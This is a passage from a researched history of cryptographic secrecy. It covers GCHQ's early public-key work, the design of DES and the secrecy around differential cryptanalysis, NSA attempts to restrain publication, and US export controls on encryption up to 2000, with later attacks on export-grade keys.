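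According to Cocks, Williamson thought of a simpler method that autumn. He wrote it up only on 10 August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976). Both sides know a base x and a modulus, and they keep only the remainder after dividing each power by the modulus. One side picks a secret number a and sends x^a, and the other picks b and sends x^b. Each raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret number, so both get x^(ab) and can use it as the key for an ordinary cipher. With x = 2, a modulus of 11, and secret numbers 3 and 4, the two sides send 8 and 5, and both get 4. With large numbers, nobody knows a fast way to find a or b from the transmissions.

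### The same ideas in public

Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, was working on the same problem with two graduate students, Whitfield Diffie and Ralph Merkle. They knew nothing of the work at GCHQ. *British Document Outlines Early Encryption Discovery* (Wayner, 1997) quotes Hellman as saying that they had been "working in a vacuum".

In June 1976 Diffie and Hellman presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference, without a working example. Ellis remarked that they were where he had started in 1969. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner, a historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a classified paper of July 1976 in which Ellis judged that the Americans had little idea how to make it work. About a month later Diffie and Hellman had a method, the same key exchange that Williamson had found. They published it that November in *New Directions in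 Cryptography*, and it is now named after them. An NSA official, Andrew Arenth, had already written in an internal memo of 15 October that non-secret encryption was no longer secret.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman followed in April 1977. That October, Merkle and Hellman presented another system, based on the difficulty of working out which numbers in a list add up to a given total. GCHQ had not anticipated it, but it turned out to be insecure.

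Secrecy seems to have slowed GCHQ's own work. The agency took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's scheme, while public researchers took ten months for the corresponding step, from the June conference to RSA. Cocks needed only one evening, so the delay was not due to a lack of ability at GCHQ. The agency had to wait until it happened to hire a number theorist and someone happened to describe the problem to him, whereas Diffie and Hellman could put it to every number theorist who read their paper. A single comparison is thin evidence, however, and the MIT group also had the published key exchange to learn from.

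### Why the agencies made little use of the idea

GCHQ considered building equipment, and its engineers preferred Williamson's method to Cocks's, but cost was the obstacle. Ellis had wanted to save the money that governments spent on distributing keys, but 1970s computers would have needed special hardware to run the calculations, and even then would have been slow. Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to complete one exchange, which would yield 1,600 bits of key. He was more hopeful than the agency about special hardware, which he thought could easily reach the speed of a telegraph.

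He was less confident about the mathematics, and in the same note he admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption because he could not prove his method secure. The journalist Duncan Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, blames the closed world of intelligence, arguing that an academic could have asked the best mathematicians anywhere for help. He quotes Williamson's wish for someone who knew more number theory, though Williamson only wanted help choosing a suitable size for his numbers. Campbell's broader point holds, since Williamson also admitted that he could not follow the new research on how hard calculations are. He could at least read that research in open journals, but the researchers had no access to his secret work.

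Another worry was that an interceptor could pose as the receiver by replacing the receiver's N with his own. The sender would unwittingly encipher the message for the interceptor, who could read it, encipher it again with the real N and pass it on. Ellis wrote in December 1977 that many people feared this would make the method unusable, according to a document quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

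Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, suggests that the armed forces had little need of public-key encryption because soldiers receive their keys through the chain of command and seldom have to talk securely to strangers. He goes too far when he adds that the British did not see their discovery as a solution to key management, since that was the problem Ellis had set out to solve. But couriers, however expensive, were workable for a military customer in a way they were not for a shopper buying from an unfamiliar company.

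GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with allied agencies, and Arenth's memo shows that the NSA knew of Williamson's work. It is unclear whether the NSA also made the discovery itself. Its former director Bobby Inman claimed that it did in the early 1970s, but Campbell notes that nobody has substantiated this and suggests that Inman may have been thinking of the British work. According to Schneier, the first military device to use public-key cryptography was a secure telephone called the STU-III, which dates to the 1980s, well after the academic papers.

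### What the outsiders added

Diffie and Hellman also proposed the digital signature, which proves who sent a message. In the example with N = 33, the owner of the secret exponent 7 can sign the number 4 by computing 4^7, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent 3, because 16^3 leaves a remainder of 4. Only someone who knows the secret exponent could have produced the 16. Cocks's scheme contained the mathematics for signatures, but Schneier says that nobody at GCHQ thought of them.

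Signatures also help against impostors, because someone both sides trust can sign the receiver's N. Cocks credits the first Diffie–Hellman paper with showing Ellis a solution to the authentication problem. GCHQ thus gained from researchers who published their work, while its own secrecy kept them from learning anything in return. When they later met, Ellis told Diffie, "You did much more with this than we did."

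Commercial use came slowly even after publication. Cocks dates experimental hardware to about 1980 and the first commercial products to about 1985. Free software for encrypting email followed in 1991, and in 1994 the browser company Netscape introduced a protocol for secure web connections. Public-key cryptography became indispensable once people began to shop online.

British secrecy also kept the technique from allies. Campbell describes an American designer of equipment for verifying arms-control treaties who first learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and started work on them at once. By 1986, monitoring devices around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan were using RSA. Cocks learned from the same magazine that others had reinvented his scheme.

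Campbell quotes Schneier asking whether British silence might have delayed the end of the Cold War. The dates make a large delay unlikely. The method became public in April 1977. If GCHQ had published Cocks's note at once, that would have happened three years and four months earlier, when hardware was too slow for most uses. Earlier publication might have made more difference to who could use the method for free. A New York Times article reproduced in UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000) reports that the first two American public-key patents did not expire until September 1997. Williamson told Wayner that Britain did not then consider mathematical equations patentable.

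### Silence after the secret was out

GCHQ kept quiet for another twenty years after RSA appeared. Because the method was now public, GCHQ was concealing only how far it had got and when. Ellis defended the general policy of secrecy in his memoir. He wrote that most scientists want to publish first, but that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it, so an agency should reveal its secrets only once it can gain nothing more from keeping them.

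Accounts differ on why GCHQ did not apply that test sooner. LinuxSecurity's summary of an interview with Cocks and the agency's former chief scientist says that GCHQ did not want to reveal how closely it worked with the NSA. Singh reports that the agency was about to announce the discovery in 1987, when the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright published *Spycatcher*, an embarrassing memoir that made officials cautious again. CESG itself says, more blandly, that it decided "on balance to keep the record internal", in an introduction that Gutmann (1997) copied to a mailing list in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*.

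Hints of the secret work still got out. Inman's remarks alerted Diffie in the early 1980s, and in 1982 Diffie took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and suddenly asked how Ellis had come to invent non-secret encryption. Ellis, who had already denied being a cryptographer, replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?"

In 1997 Cocks was due to present new work on public-key cryptography at a conference in Cirencester, where people would inevitably ask whether he had helped invent it. CESG had also begun serving a wider market across government and wanted more public recognition. Ellis died on 25 November. CESG posted the documents on its website in mid-December, and Cocks spoke on 18 December.

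At first historians had only retyped copies, which Judith Field of the British Society for the History of Mathematics told Campbell was thoroughly unsatisfactory. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that in 2016 GCHQ released scans of two papers Ellis wrote in 1970. A contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange compared scans with the retyped versions and found only formatting differences and a few typing errors. Arenth's memo, from an agency in another country, is further evidence that GCHQ did not invent the dates afterwards.

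### A public cipher with secret reasons

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted one in 1974. The bureau published it for comment in March 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA helped evaluate it. Anyone could read the complete specification, but IBM would not explain some of its design choices.

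DES encrypts 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key, in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes half of the data with part of the key and feeds the result into eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which takes in six bits and puts out four. Without the S-boxes, the cipher would be linear and easy to break. The security of DES therefore depended on the values in these tables, and outsiders did not know how IBM had chosen them.

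Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM design team, finally gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He writes that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack that no one had published, and chose the S-boxes to resist it. People at IBM called it the "T attack", and outsiders later named it differential cryptanalysis.

The attack exploits the way DES mixes in the key. It uses an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who follows one message through the cipher soon gets lost, because unknown key bits alter the input to every S-box. But suppose the attacker encrypts two messages, a and b, under the same key k. Then

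(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key has cancelled out. With six arbitrary key bits, the calculation looks like this:

| | First message | Second message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message bits | 101100 | 011000 | 110100 |
| Key bits | 010011 | 010011 | 000000 |
| Input to the S-box | 111111 | 001011 | 110100 |

The attacker does not know either S-box input, but knows that they differ by 110100 whatever the key is, and can use this to predict how the outputs differ. Thirty-two pairs of inputs differ by 110100, and their outputs can differ in sixteen ways, so an even spread would give two pairs to each output difference. Coppersmith notes that in one of the S-boxes only eight of the sixteen ever occur, and that the difference 0010 occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who predicts 0010 will therefore be right a quarter of the time.

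The attacker then predicts how a difference between two messages will change in each round of the cipher, and gets the target machine to encrypt a huge number of pairs with the right starting difference. When two encrypted messages differ as predicted, the predictions for the earlier rounds were probably right too, and the attacker can use them to work out bits of the key.

### How IBM strengthened DES

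The chance that such a prediction comes true is roughly the product of the chances at every S-box the difference reaches, so IBM wanted each chance to be small and the difference to reach many S-boxes. One of its rules allowed no more than eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference to produce the same output difference, so each chance is at most a quarter. Another required that if two inputs differ in one bit, their outputs differ in at least two. The wiring between rounds then sends those bits to different S-boxes, so a small difference spreads.

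One kind of pattern partly escaped these rules. In it, the difference reaches three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in the rounds between. IBM arranged the S-boxes to make even the best pattern of this kind improbable. The chance that it survives one of its active rounds is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192

or about 1 in 234. An attacker can get around the first and last few rounds but has to predict the twelve in the middle, six of which are active. The chance of success is therefore (35/8192)^6, or about 1 in 160 trillion.

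The attack on the full cipher that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published in the early 1990s needed roughly the same number of messages. They total more than a thousand terabytes, and the attacker has to choose them and have them encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key. Trying all 72 quadrillion possible keys takes more calculations, but the attacker can do those on his own computer. Coppersmith therefore considered the attack infeasible in practice.

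In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. They could break a version with eight rounds instead of sixteen in two minutes on a personal computer.

### Why IBM kept quiet, and what people suspected

After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided not to publish its design rules. Anyone who read them could have worked out the attack, which was effective against many other ciphers. Coppersmith writes that disclosure would have weakened "the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries" in cryptography.

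The request apparently came from the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) reports that, according to IBM, the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and the agency had asked the company not to discuss this publicly. It is less clear how much the NSA taught IBM. Coppersmith presents the attack as something his team knew. But *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by NIST, the successor to the Bureau of Standards, reports that the leader of the design team, Walter Tuchman, told a public workshop he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about. If the NSA knew the attack before IBM did, the secret discovery came before 1974.

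The silence led critics to suspect that the NSA had weakened the S-boxes or hidden a trapdoor in them, a flaw that would let the agency read messages without the key. At a workshop in September 1977, participants judged the algorithm sound but complained that they could not fully assess it without IBM's design criteria. The Senate committee investigated and reported in April 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design. But the full study was classified, so the public again had to trust people who had seen the secret material.

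Coppersmith said in 1994 that IBM had been hiding a strength of the cipher, not a weakness. The critics were wrong about the S-boxes but right that the 56-bit key was too short. The Senate committee found that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key. In 1998 a civil-liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for about $130,000 that could find a DES key in four and a half days on average.

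DES became the most widely used cipher in the world despite the suspicion, but the government could not settle the argument. In internal lectures in 1981, an NSA speaker raised the question of whether the agency could break DES and answered, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." He explained that a "no" would reveal an upper limit to the agency's abilities and a "yes" a lower limit, and that either would help opponents judge their own ciphers. Under this rule, the agency could not reassure the public that it was unable to break DES, even if that was true.

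### The attack comes back

Outsiders came close to discovering the attack as early as September 1976, when Hellman, Merkle, Diffie and four colleagues completed a study of DES. They recovered several of IBM's design rules by analysing the S-boxes, but did not find the attack those rules helped to defend against.

The first public traces of the attack appeared twelve years later, in work on a cipher called FEAL. It came from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and its designers described it as better than DES in several respects. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke its four-round version by comparing the encryptions of related messages. Biham and Shamir began to study the differences between such encryptions the same year. At a conference in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES without explaining it, so the audience learned that such an attack existed but not how it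 worked. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on FEAL that needed only twenty chosen messages, and Biham and Shamir soon published several papers of their own.

Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir, shortly before their book went to press, that IBM had known about the attack since 1974. He would not say whether it was the strongest attack on DES his team had known.

The strength of DES may have helped to keep the secret. From 1975, nearly every outside cryptographer who wanted a cipher to attack chose DES, which IBM had designed so that the secret technique would barely work on it. Biham and Shamir write that FEAL, which had no such protection, motivated the first version of their attack. If the most studied cipher had been weak against the technique, outsiders might have found it years earlier.

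### How the two secrets compare

The public discoveries came after the secret ones by the following intervals.

| Technique | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 (Ellis's paper) | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption based on factoring | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years 4 months |
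| Key exchange | Autumn 1974 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier (IBM) | 1988 (first ideas) to 1990 (published method) | 14 to 16 years |

The third lag depends on when Williamson had the idea. Counted from his written note of August 1976, it is only three months.

The lags measure the agencies' lead over academics, who wanted to solve a problem and publish first and did not know that anyone was ahead of them. GCHQ and the NSA were competing with foreign governments, and worried most about the Soviet Union. The lags do not show the agencies' lead over Soviet cryptographers, who may have found both techniques early, late or never, and would not have announced it. The NSA lecturer complained that in more than thirty years of research the agency had found almost no unclassified Soviet statement about how the country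 protected its communications.

He also warned his audience against thinking only of the Soviet Union, because some information that would be of little use to such a sophisticated opponent would be extremely valuable to other countries. This would help explain the decision about DES, since publishing differential cryptanalysis would have taught every government with a mediocre cipher how to find its faults. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, had a similar worry about public-key cryptography in 1979. He expected the agency's technical advantage to erode as outsiders discovered and spread ideas that it believed it alone had known.

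Silence about differential cryptanalysis therefore plausibly gave American codebreakers up to sixteen years to use the attack on foreign ciphers that had no defence against it. No public list exists of what they read that way. DES users benefited too, since the cipher protected them from the attack whether or not they had heard of it. GCHQ's silence is harder to justify on these grounds, because the agency built no equipment that used its discovery and gained no new way to read other people's messages. At most, its silence delayed other governments' access to a better method of distributing keys by a few years.

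Besides raising suspicion, the DES secret left cipher designers without access to IBM's rules unable to protect their ciphers against an attack they did not know about. Some of those designers were American. Biham and Shamir used their method against Khafre, a cipher by Merkle, and against Snefru, a function that Merkle proposed for Xerox to produce short fingerprints of long messages. Gross similarly found that secrecy about wartime patents held back inventors at home.

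Neither secret is known to have made a rival work harder. Flerov could infer an American bomb project because physicists who had been publishing suddenly stopped. Government cryptographers had never published, so nobody could infer anything new from their silence in the 1970s. The refusal to explain DES was different because people could see that IBM was withholding something. This gave academics a puzzle, and they spent much of the next fifteen years on DES. Most of them would probably have studied any serious cipher that was published, since they had had almost nothing to study before DES.

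By 1994 the outsiders had probably advanced further in cryptanalysis than the designers of DES had in 1974. The Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui had just developed another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed less data and did not require the attacker to choose the messages. Coppersmith described a design rule that would have protected DES better against this attack but that, as far as he recalled, IBM had not used.

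## Fights over publishing and exporting cryptography, 1977–2000

By the summer of 1977 anyone could read how public-key cryptography worked, so the US government could no longer keep the technique secret. The NSA still hoped to slow its spread and first tried to restrain publication, with little success. Later it relied on export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send a product or technical knowledge abroad. Strict controls lasted until 2000 and held back strong encryption much more than the attempts to restrain publication did.

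### A warning about arms law

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which had published Diffie and Hellman's work and was about to host more cryptography papers at Cornell University. He warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports. His warning had some basis, because American law classed cryptography as a munition and also covered technical data about munitions. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says that officials have applied this rule even to open scientific meetings inside the United States, because a foreigner in the audience could take the data abroad.

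Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed. Corrigan-Gibbs's *Keeping Secrets* reports that Stanford's lawyer told Hellman he thought publishing was legal, but that if a court found Hellman guilty, the university could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students let him present their papers at Cornell while they stood on the stage. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that lawyers at MIT advised Rivest to stop mailing out the RSA paper. He and his co-authors soon decided to resume. The government prosecuted nobody.

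Hellman had tried to avoid this conflict by asking NSA staff which areas of research to stay out of, but they would not tell him. The agency could not warn researchers off its secret work without revealing some of it.

### Secrecy orders on two inventions

In 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on cryptographic inventions, as it had on thousands of wartime patent applications. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later he learned that he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked to anyone but federal agents. The office did not justify the order or say how long it would last (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Carl Nicolai and fellow engineers in Seattle received another order,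 for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell.

Both groups protested and newspapers took up their cases. Officials lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. The orders kept the two inventions secret for a few months, but the publicity made them far better known than most patent applications.

### Inman looks for a way to control research

Meyer had written his letter on Bobby Inman's first day as director of the NSA. Inman asked an internal panel for advice, and it gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask companies and academics to cooperate voluntarily.

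He seems to have first tried for a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which the government read as making nuclear-weapons information secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The NSA's internal history calls his bill "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. The Justice Department also had legal doubts. In a memorandum that Landau quotes, it judged the existing arms-export rules unconstitutional where they stopped private researchers from disclosing their own ideas.

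The government could also control research through funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much academic work, agreed in 1977 to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals. In 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the likely results of two proposals, by Adleman and Rivest, would seriously harm national security. He suggested that the NSA might fund the work instead. Adleman feared that the NSA would then classify it. The NSF eventually funded both men.

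Reviewers of grant proposals can block only the discoveries that applicants foresee. The NSA had already reviewed and approved the earlier grant that Rivest used to develop RSA, because his proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat", according to its own history.

### Voluntary review

That left voluntary cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

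In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary trial scheme instead. Authors would send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors would not have to comply with the NSA's requests. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought poor security in private business was a greater danger than published research, and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

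The NSA asked for very few changes. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982, two of which the NSA thought had implications for national security. Landau counted 35 over roughly the same period, with "minor changes" suggested in two. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* reports that researchers had submitted more than 500 papers by January 1988. The NSA would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher had withheld work at its request. Inman recalled that the scheme lasted a decade and collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

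Authors who expected trouble could choose not to take part, so these figures may understate how many papers worried the agency. The agency particularly feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Biham and Shamir's papers on differential cryptanalysis arguably fit that description when they appeared in the early 1990s. A voluntary American scheme could not have stopped two researchers in Israel from publishing them.

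The NSA had serious reasons to worry about publication. It feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or learn from published attacks that their existing ciphers were weak. American equipment was also at risk. Some machines from soon after the Second World War were still in service in 1982, and the agency was designing others for use until 2030, so a new idea in a journal could cut decades from a machine's useful life. Differential cryptanalysis, then still unpublished, was at least one real secret of the kind the agency said it was protecting.

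The controversy does not seem to have drawn many more people into the field. In the two years after the study group reported, cryptology proposals to the NSF rose 10%, the same as in other areas of theoretical computer science. This is also evidence against critics' fear that review would scare researchers away, though Landau warned that two years was too short to tell. Seven thousand people asked MIT for the RSA paper, but they were responding to an article in *Scientific American* that came out before *Science* reported on Meyer's letter. The discoveries and the new business need for encryption explain the field's growth better.

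### The zero-knowledge order of 1987

Another secrecy order showed that such orders could do little once researchers had begun to discuss their work. In July 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, at Israel's Weizmann Institute, applied for an American patent on a method of proving identity with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a claim is true without revealing why.

In a simplified version of their scheme, the holder of an identity card has a secret number s and publishes a number calculated from its square. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large number that nobody knows how to factor. The card picks a random number r and sends its square. The checker then asks at random for either r or r × s, and tests the reply by squaring it. An impostor can prepare for only one of these requests, so he has an even chance of passing each round and less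 than a one in a million chance of passing twenty. The checker learns nothing about s, because each reply is either r or s multiplied by an r that the checker never sees.

In January 1987, three days before the deadline, the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the request of the US Army. The inventors had spent the previous summer lecturing on the method in Israel, Europe and the United States. American colleagues and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA, and the order was lifted within two days. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir publicly thanked it for its help. Landau suggests the agency helped because it could follow outside research more easily if researchers kept sending in their papers.

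### How the export rules worked

Diffie and Landau (2005) argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the government soon recognised it could still control products, though not research. Encryption was on the Munitions List, which the State Department administered with advice from the NSA. A company needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which was impossible for a firm that sold through shops. The department could take as long as it liked and could refuse even if the customer could buy the same thing elsewhere. No court could review its decision.

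The Commerce Department ran a milder export system than the State Department's, for goods with both civilian and military uses. Commerce had to decide on applications within 120 days, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether foreign firms sold an equivalent. Much of the dispute was therefore about which products to move from State to Commerce.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
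| 1983 | A single licence can cover many customers |
| 1990 | Products that only verify identity or detect tampering move to Commerce |
| 1992 | Mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits moves to Commerce |
| 1996 | Most other commercial encryption moves to Commerce. For two years, firms can export 56-bit products if they promise to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys |
| September 1998 | Exports of 56-bit products become freer without that promise |
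| January 2000 | Key length largely stops mattering. Retail products need one technical review |
| July 2000 | Licences end for exports to the European Union and several other countries |

The government and the software industry negotiated the 40-bit limit. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) could find no technical basis for the number and concluded that it was probably a political compromise. The exemption also set a 512-bit limit on the public-key part of a product, which the sender and receiver use to agree on a key.

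A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In summer 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, tried a little more than half of them in eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, and read a test message sent with Netscape's export software. The following January an MIT student did the same in eight days with one $83,000 machine. It tested 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and more than 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

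Even so, the NSA disliked 40-bit encryption. At an average of just under eight days per key, the student's machine could have decrypted about 48 messages a year. The agency surely had faster equipment, but its interception systems had only a fraction of a second to determine whether a message was worth recording. Diffie and Landau point out that widespread use of even weak encryption would make that sorting much harder.

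### Clipper, PGP and Bernstein

In 1993 the government instead proposed a new 80-bit cipher, known as Clipper after the chip that contained it, with a trapdoor for government access. Federal agencies would hold each device's key in separate parts. Clipper would have protected users much better than DES against everyone except the government. It became an official standard in 1994, but few customers wanted it.

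Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading without a company that the government could regulate. Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email program whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. The investigation ended without explanation, and Diffie and Landau suggest the book may have been the reason. In 1994 officials had ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported without a licence, but a diskette with the same programs needed one.

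Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his cipher's code electronically, arguing that the licence requirement violated freedom of speech. A district court agreed in 1996 and an appeals court in 1999, but the appeals judges withdrew their opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules and persuaded the court that the dispute was moot. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the government can require a licence to publish such code.

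By then the controls had few defenders outside the security agencies. Online shopping needed encryption, and programmers around the world could add it to open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. Revelations about an American eavesdropping network called Echelon had made European governments more eager to protect their communications. In September 1999, after a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives, Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, announced that the administration would loosen them itself.

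### Did the controls delay strong encryption?

The National Research Council gave the most careful assessment. At Congress's request, it assembled sixteen experts, thirteen of whom received security clearances. They concluded that export controls had had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of cryptography worldwide. American firms accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology and could not freely sell strong encryption abroad. Very few foreign firms offered ordinary software with encryption built in. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in the same year found no foreign general-purpose program with this feature.

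The controls also affected Americans, even though they could legally use any encryption they liked. Diffie and Landau explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and that producing a separate, stronger version for the home market was expensive and showed foreign customers that they were getting something worse. *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996), a bulletin from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, quotes the National Research Council's finding that export controls had reduced "the domestic availability" of strong encryption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the administration used export rules to influence what Americans could buy.

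The NSA disputed this. In written answers that the Houston journalist Abernathy (1992) published in *The NSA Papers*, the agency said it knew of no American firm that the export laws had prevented from making or using encryption at home, and that it approved more than 90% of the licence applications the State Department referred to it. Both statements may be true without refuting the critics, because firms often gave up before applying. One company told the council that, because it expected trouble, it had removed all cryptography from a product, including features for checking users' identities, which the rules allowed. Distributors of Kerberos, a program for checking identities on a network, also removed its encryption code.

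The length of the delay is harder to establish. The council pointed out that few Americans used encryption either, which suggests that many people did not care about security. But the United States is a poor comparison, since the controls had weakened the products on sale there too. Inman later said that strong systems had become available and "there was no demand" outside governments. The delay is clearer for web browsers. In 1999 an Irish competitor was still advertising that the export versions of Netscape and Microsoft's browser were limited to 40-bit keys, four years after Doligez had publicly broken encryption of that strength.

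### Did business move abroad?

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted the encryption products that foreign firms were selling. They started with a database that a security company had kept since 1993, then spent three weeks mainly searching the web, but also posting requests to mailing lists and reading trade publications.

| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
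|---|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| British products | 119 | 139 |
| German products | 76 | 104 |

At least 167 of the 805 products, about one in five, used ciphers stronger than DES. Hoffman and colleagues had tested some foreign products over the years and judged them about as good as American ones on average.

A count of products does not show how many people bought them. Some of the 149 additions may have been older products that the earlier searches had missed. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. Still, the survey shows that foreigners could make strong encryption themselves.

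The German firm Brokat is better evidence that American companies lost business because of the controls. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market, according to a government advisory committee that the survey quotes. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the American firms also lost sales of other software. Firms in Finland, Estonia and New Zealand also advertised that they were free from American rules, and some American companies bought or financed foreign ones so they could ship from abroad.

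These cases do not show that the controls created most of the foreign industry. Hoffman and colleagues themselves say that the United States was not losing the technology, because the expertise already existed in many countries. Foreigners had submitted ten of the fifteen candidates to replace DES as the American standard. Foreign sellers also remained numerous long after the rules changed. Schneier (2016), in *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*, found 619 sellers of encryption products, two-thirds of them outside the United States.

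### What the NSA could still read

Export controls could preserve intelligence access only where a target would otherwise have used stronger encryption. The National Research Council noted that major powers designed their own ciphers, some of them practically unbreakable, which export rules could not affect. Technically able people could download strong encryption software from the internet. The gains probably came from less careful targets, who used whatever encryption their equipment provided. Supporters of the controls told the council that much of the traffic the United States intercepted was still unencrypted.

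Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose access to communications as encryption spread, and they wanted to delay that loss. The existence of foreign encryption products therefore did not by itself make export controls a failure. Licence applications also gave the government details of what companies were developing. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, concede that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years.

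No public record shows what intelligence the delay produced, so nobody outside the agencies can weigh it against the harm the delay caused. Inman said much later that less foreign traffic had become encrypted than he had feared. He added that he would now have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies, and cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter. According to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA moved in the mid-1990s from delaying encryption in communications networks to helping private companies secure them, even though its targets could use the same protection.

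### Weak keys that outlived the rules

In the 1990s, software makers who wanted to sell abroad built weak "export-grade" modes into the protocol that secures web connections, so that foreign browsers could connect to American servers. After 2000 nobody needed these modes, but many servers still supported them.

In March 2015 researchers in Europe and at Microsoft disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could alter their opening messages to request an export-grade 512-bit RSA key from the server. Because of programming errors, several major browsers accepted this weak key although they had not requested it. The attacker could factor it in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power, and many servers kept the same key for long periods. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were initially vulnerable. The researchers demonstrated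 the attack on the NSA's public website.

Two months later a team from France and the United States announced Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. It exploited a flaw in the protocol, so even a correctly written browser was at risk if it accepted short keys. About 8% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable, and most of their servers used one of two 512-bit prime numbers. After about a week of computation on one of these primes, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Browser makers responded by refusing such short keys, which the government had stopped requiring fifteen years earlier.

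## How long secret leads lasted: estimates from 1989 to the 2020s

The NSA fought over publication and exports to keep the lead it believed it had. While those fights continued, Kantrowitz (1989), a Dartmouth engineering professor, argued that secrecy helps an organisation for a short time and then damages it. Cryptographers have since estimated several times how far ahead the NSA was, and a few dated cases help to check their estimates.

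### Kantrowitz's argument

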